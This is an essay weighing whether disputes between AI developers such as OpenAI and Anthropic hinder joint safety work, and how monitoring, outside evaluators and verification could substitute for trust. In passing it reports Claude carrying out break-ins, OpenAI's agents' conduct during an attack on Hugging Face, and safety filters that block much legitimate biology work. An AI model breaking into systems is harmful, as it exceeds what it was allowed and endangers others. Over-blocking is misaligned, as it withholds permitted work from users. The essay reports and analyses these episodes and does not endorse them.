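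OpenAI's essay proposes that society limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, raising the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold of capability. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

Both proposals would make further progress depend on better safeguards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, which was a direct answer to OpenAI's earlier proposal. But OpenAI's main idea is a ceiling on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and none of Amodei's five principles sets one. His essay also said that states should be free to go further than a federal law in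 most areas, which was in effect a reply to critics of the bill Anthropic had circulated in October.

OpenAI's essay leaves out most of what Amodei asked for. It doesn't mention Anthropic, a waiting period, licensed testers or a power to block models. It also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the limit. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei is more specific about enforcement, but according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he leaves the numerical thresholds to a qualified agency and presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

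The two plans could be combined. For example, a law might use OpenAI's measure and require any developer whose model scored below a certain perplexity to prove that outsiders could monitor it. If the proof was inadequate, an agency could halt training, using the enforcement from Anthropic's plan.

A few hours was too little time for OpenAI to work out a reply to the legislative plan in Amodei's essay, so its silence about the essay should not be read as a snub. The companies also had the subscribers' antitrust suit to worry about, and a cautious lawyer would prefer two separate essays to a joint one. But eleven weeks after the September endorsements, OpenAI, one of the two leading developers, was still saying that it lacked the assurance that cooperation requires. It wrote that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable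 standards."

Agreement that development should slow down is not strong evidence of trust either. UA.News reports the journalist Reed Albergotti's view that a slowdown suits the developers financially, because each more capable model costs far more than the last. Two companies that both want to spend less can call for restraint without trusting each other's promises. The Business Times reports that the developers also support three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. This support doesn't require trust either, because the bills would mainly restrict Chinese competitors.

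Around the same time, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and four other companies signed a document urging a rapid move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, after advances that could weaken current encryption, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. The danger was specific, the government was asking for the same thing, and no signatory had to delay a model. Under those conditions, a year of public disputes between two of the signatories seems to be no great obstacle to joint work.

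### The cases side by side

| Date | Dispute | Joint work around it | Who cooperated | What the order of events can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2026 | Anthropic's split from OpenAI and later quarrels | Frontier Model Forum, with a research fund and shared data | Companies | Some sharing continued in April 2026, on a problem that cost them all money |
| February 2024 to May 2026 | Musk's suit against OpenAI | Seoul commitments during the first suit; White House accord after the verdict | Executives | Opponents in court can sign the same statement |
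| Summer 2025 | Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access to Claude | Each company tested the other's models | Researchers, with permission | The dispute did not stop publication; the tests were already over |
| February 2026 | Super Bowl advertisements and the summit photograph | None known to have begun or ended | Nobody | Almost nothing |
| February to March 2026 | OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Court brief and letter on Anthropic's two limits | Staff acting on their own | Staff may back a rival while executives quarrel |
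| July to September 2026 | Credit for the Navier–Stokes result | July letter, then endorsements and matching promises on evaluators | Staff, then executives | The quarrel did not prevent an agreement on aims that was probably already forming |
| November 2026 | No open quarrel, but different views on who should enforce limits | Two separate proposals and a possible common measure | Executives, separately | Similar aims have not yet produced a joint plan |

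None of these disputes is known to have ended a joint safety project, though the joint work never included a binding limit on training. The deepest cooperation, the mutual testing, came before the disputes of 2026, and most of what came after them was statements and parallel promises. Disputes could have made cooperation shallower, but the same pattern could have arisen because the tests were a one-off pilot, because lawyers had become more worried about competition law, or because each company had more to hide as its models improved.

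Seven cases can't separate these explanations, particularly when the same two companies appear in most of them. The cases also come from news coverage, which is more likely to report a quarrel if surprising unity follows it. A joint test that two research teams decided not to propose leaves no record. Even if half of all quarrels ended a project before it was proposed, the public history could look the same as it does now.

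Some apparent reconciliations are bound to occur by chance. Suppose developers do something together six times a year, at random, regardless of how they are getting on. Any four-week period then has about a 37% chance of including at least one joint act. With four separate quarrels, the chance that a joint act follows at least one of them within four weeks is about 84%. One such case is therefore no evidence that the quarrel brought the companies together, or even that they had got over it.

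The Forum could provide much better evidence without revealing any secrets. It presumably knows when each member reported a threat or vulnerability, so an outside researcher could count the reports by month. If reports from OpenAI and Anthropic fell after the Pentagon quarrel while those from Amazon and Microsoft held steady, that would suggest the quarrel deterred reporting. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic might instead have risen, perhaps because their security teams were worried enough to ignore their chief executives. The researcher would need to count only serious reports, because a company that wanted to look cooperative could send its rivals many trivial ones.

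## The argument about distrusting and criticising rivals

The public record cannot settle whether quarrels between developers deter joint work, but some people have seen the question from inside. In his letter to former colleagues at Anthropic, dated 26 November 2026, Zarkesh argued that the company's distrust of its competitors obstructs the slowdown it is asking for. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

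1. A developer that thinks it is likelier than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to stay ahead of them.
2. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier forward largely on the grounds that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead.
3. The better Anthropic's staff think of their rivals, the harder it becomes to justify their own speed, so they have an incentive to think badly of those rivals.
4. Pacing requires developers to trust each other, because even with outside evaluators there will be judgement calls, and each company has to believe that the others are trying to keep to the spirit of the agreement.
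5. Anthropic's distrust therefore gets in the way of pacing.

Public facts partly support the first premise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone because it didn't want to fall behind less careful companies. But Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with letting evaluators in, delaying its next model and moving researchers to safety work, so it doesn't always put staying ahead first. The second premise is partly public too, though Amodei also justifies staying at the frontier by saying that other companies take more notice of a leader.

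The third premise rests mostly on Zarkesh's own experience. He found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that his work might have made the world worse, and he says he didn't realize until he left how much motivated reasoning he had been doing. In a part of the letter quoted in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he calls his earlier view of Sam Altman "far too cynical." This is good evidence that the incentive affected him, but not that it affects most of his colleagues. He also changed his mind during hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, including employees of its competitors, who have their own reasons to think Anthropic judges them too harshly.

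Anthropic's staff may be right to distrust rival developers even though they have an incentive to do so. Staff at OpenAI or xAI have the same incentive, since they can justify hurrying more easily if they think badly of whichever company would lead instead.

The fourth premise is a general claim about agreements and needs no inside knowledge. Zarkesh also claims that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and of China have already hampered cooperation. There is little outside evidence for this, since no public dispute is known to have ended a joint safety project. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) supports part of the claim. It reported in July that Anthropic was more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even when the two were not far apart on substance.

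EconoTimes reports that Zarkesh also criticised Amodei for dismissively mentioning OpenAI's perplexity disclosure, apparently in the essay of 30 November. Diario TI had described Amodei as welcoming the disclosure. If readers can disagree this much about whether a remark was friendly, Anthropic and OpenAI can easily misread each other. EconoTimes reports no reply from either company to the letter.

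### The race to the top

In September, a month before the letter, Amodei had defended the strategy that Zarkesh doubts, describing the race to the top as an attempt to "make safety something on which AI companies compete." After Anthropic responded to criticism of its leaked bill, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on 19 October that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei answered at length two days later.

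Calvin had listed nine things that he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim to put safety first. The table groups them by how Amodei answered, following Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for pacing |
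| Dropping the pledge to pause alone; writing a separate and weaker framework to comply with the law | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| Telling Congress that Claude's break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which Anthropic later retracted; saying "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

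Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included supporting SB 53, refusing the Pentagon's terms, and calling in June for the government to be able to block models. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to a small group of partners working on defence. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them.

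The list is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. But the race to the top also requires rivals to raise their standards because Anthropic raised its own, and in two of Amodei's examples they apparently did not, though both of Anthropic's policies may be right. He said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes win sales by advertising looser filters. He also said that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was still the only frontier developer to refuse sales to companies controlled from China.

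Amodei argued that the strategy works far better if a company at the frontier practises it. That seems plausible, because researchers and customers care more about what a leading company does. The argument also lets Anthropic defend almost any spending on faster progress as part of its safety strategy, including the chips and computing deals on Calvin's list. This is close to Zarkesh's first premise, but Amodei thinks this reason is a good one, while Zarkesh thinks it has become too easy to invoke.

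Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a different objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you think you would do it more safely than others. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. By that standard, improving rivals' safety practices isn't enough if they all continue to race.

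### Did rivals copy a standard because a leader set it?

Anthropic's best-known candidate is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first to have one. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

The order of publication fits the race to the top, but it also has other possible explanations. METR had helped develop the idea of such policies and was promoting it to the whole industry. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments later required frameworks from all signatories. Some of the other developers would probably have written a policy even if Anthropic had never published its own.

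A better test would compare practices that Anthropic adopted first with similar ones that outside experts recommended but no leading developer had adopted. If, within a year, rivals took up six in ten of Anthropic's practices and four in ten of the others, Anthropic's example would account for the uptake of roughly two in ten of its practices. Even that estimate would be too high if Anthropic tended to pick practices that were about to become popular.

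If a rival's policy shared an odd feature with Anthropic's, such as a threshold with no technical reason behind it, copying would be the most likely explanation. Internal documents would be even stronger evidence, especially if a manager at OpenAI had written that the company needed a practice because it was losing recruits to Anthropic. That would be evidence from outside Anthropic for Amodei's story about new recruits.

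Embedded evaluators are the clearest case so far of a developer following a rival's example, since Altman openly promised to match Anthropic's commitment despite his bad relations with Amodei. This is some evidence against Zarkesh's view that it is hard to lead people by example after you have "alienated" them. OpenAI's version may be weaker than Anthropic's, though. Mowshowitz called it "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195* in November.

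Developers can also influence each other to weaken safety commitments. OpenAI adopted its escape clause before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the first change made the second easier, but if the order of events is enough to credit Anthropic with the industry's frameworks, it is also enough to credit OpenAI with some influence here.

Rivals also can't copy restraint they don't know about. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race. He claims the delay shaped Anthropic's culture, and it may have, but it didn't stop OpenAI from starting the race a few months later.

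When OpenAI published its perplexity scores, it called on other developers to do the same, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. If Anthropic publishes comparable scores soon after the restrictions from its share sale end, that will be some evidence that good practices can spread from OpenAI to Anthropic as well as in the other direction.

### The case for public criticism

Zarkesh wants Anthropic to be more charitable towards its rivals. Wiblin wants more people to criticise all the companies, including journalists, advocates, outside experts and the companies' own staff. He thinks AI is moving too fast for governments to be the only check, since a law can take years to pass, whereas the public can get angry within a day. He also thinks criticism has achieved a lot with little effort, partly because many people at these companies want to do the right thing and respond when someone shows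 them that they haven't.

Anthropic's leaked bill supports him up to a point. When the draft leaked, a company spokesperson called it "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Two days later Anthropic promised to revise it, and little had changed in between except that the bill had been criticised. But a promise to revise a draft commits the company to little, and thezvi thought the reply addressed only minor parts of the problem.

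Experimental evidence also suggests that gossip can help a group cooperate. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, had 216 people play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. In a typical version, four players get $10 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $20. But players get back only 50 cents for each dollar they put in, so anyone can do better by keeping their money and sharing what the others contribute.

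Players changed groups between rounds. In some versions of the game, they could send a note about a former partner's behaviour to that partner's next group, and in one version the new group could also vote to exclude someone. People readily sent these notes, and groups used them to exclude selfish players. The remaining players could then contribute with less fear of being exploited. When excluded players returned, they contributed about as much as those who had never been excluded.

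The experiment applies better to outside critics than to rival developers. Players who sent notes were leaving the group, so they had little to gain by lying, whereas Anthropic may win customers if people believe the worst about OpenAI. Exclusion also punished players by keeping them out of the next round, but OpenAI can keep training and selling models if other developers stop working with it. Customers, cloud companies and recruits can withhold something a developer needs, so criticism is probably most useful when it reaches them.

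### When punishment provokes retaliation

*Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) studied what happens when people can retaliate, which the gossip experiment did not allow. Players first contributed to a shared pot and then could pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Earlier experiments had found that this kind of punishment raises contributions. Nikiforakis added a stage in which players learned who had punished them and could punish those people in return.

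Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish those who didn't contribute, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no option to punish. So a threat of revenge can do damage even when little revenge takes place, because it deters people from objecting.

People can also punish the wrong targets. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had, and punishment increased cooperation much less there. Competitors could similarly punish a developer for its strict safeguards if they treat the safeguards as an insult.

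These were games between strangers for small sums, so we can't infer from them how often Altman would retaliate against Amodei. But they suggest a reason to leave some criticism to people outside the companies. METR or a journalist can report a fault at OpenAI without giving OpenAI a competitor to retaliate against. A developer can still punish outsiders by withdrawing an evaluator's access or no longer answering a reporter's questions.

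### Acts, motives and refusals to deal

A developer can criticise a rival in at least three ways, which affect cooperation differently. It can criticise a specific act, as Amodei did when he described how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. It can attribute a bad motive, as he did when he accused Altman of lying about the Pentagon contract. Or it can refuse to deal with the rival, as Anthropic did when it withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude for ordinary use in 2025.

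Outsiders can check a claim about an act, and the rival can answer it by correcting the fault or showing that the claim is wrong. Soares's essay makes a claim of this kind when it objects to Amodei's statement that Jacob Coxon hadn't resigned mainly over Anthropic. Soares reports that Coxon disavowed the statement almost immediately. He also calls Anthropic's communications "slimy", a judgement of character that the company can hardly disprove.

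A settled belief about a rival's motives can also make it impossible for the rival to provide reassurance. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI sincerely wants pacing. It thinks a sincere company would publish its perplexity scores with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.4. If OpenAI publishes, Anthropic's estimate that it is sincere rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%, which would just be enough for caution in the first payoff example for two developers. If Anthropic instead assumes that an insincere company would have published just as readily, the estimate stays at 50%, however much OpenAI gave up by publishing. Zarkesh's third premise is worrying because a company with a reason to think badly of its rivals can explain away each new piece of evidence without saying anything false.

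Refusing to deal with a rival is sometimes necessary, for example if the rival uses shared test data to build competing products. But unlike distrust or criticism, refusing to deal stops a company from learning about the rival.

Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may have proposed limits based on perplexity because they would favour OpenAI. If Anthropic knew this was true, it could correctly accuse OpenAI of self-interest in public, but the same accusation would apply to nearly every proposal, including Anthropic's own draft bill. As Zarkesh says, each company's preferences about regulation will reflect its competitive interests to some degree.

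Refusing to discuss the proposal could be a mistake even then. Suppose the limit would set Anthropic back 3 units and OpenAI only 1, and the reduction in shared risk is worth 5 to each. OpenAI would gain 4 overall and Anthropic would gain 2, so Anthropic should accept if it can't get better terms. If the limit set Anthropic back 6, it would lose 1 by accepting, so it should ask for different terms.

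Criticising the proposal itself would be more useful. Anthropic could name the second measure it wants alongside perplexity, to cover the later stages of training. OpenAI may resist if its motive is mostly selfish, but it will have to give reasons that outsiders can judge. Anthropic's suspicion is still a reason to read the terms closely and insist on stronger checks, because a self-interested rival is more likely to exploit any loophole.

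### Cooperating with a rival that has a poor record

Someone at Anthropic might reply to Zarkesh that it would be irresponsible to be charitable towards a company with OpenAI's record, and people at OpenAI could say the same about Anthropic. If one company slows down because it trusts the other, and the other cheats, everyone may have to live with a powerful model from the less careful company.

The objection is a good reason not to take a rival at its word, but companies can still cooperate if they can verify each other's conduct. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 40% chance that OpenAI would cheat on a limit. If evaluators would catch nine out of ten breaches early enough for Anthropic to respond, the chance that OpenAI cheats without being caught in time is 4%. Anthropic doesn't need to change its opinion of OpenAI, although it now has to trust the evaluators.

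Arms control offers a precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, which trusted each other very little, agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side visited the other's sites, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019. The case suggests that verification can substitute for trust, but that it is still needed after the original missiles are destroyed.

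Zarkesh's fourth premise is most convincing when applied to safety work, which is harder to judge than missiles are to count. An evaluator can confirm when a training run began but may struggle to decide whether a project that improves both safety and capability breaks the rules. The companies could reduce this difficulty by agreeing on examples in advance and letting a third party rule on other cases. Each company would then need to trust the others only to accept rulings they dislike, and could test whether they do so in small cases before relying on it for a pause that costs billions.
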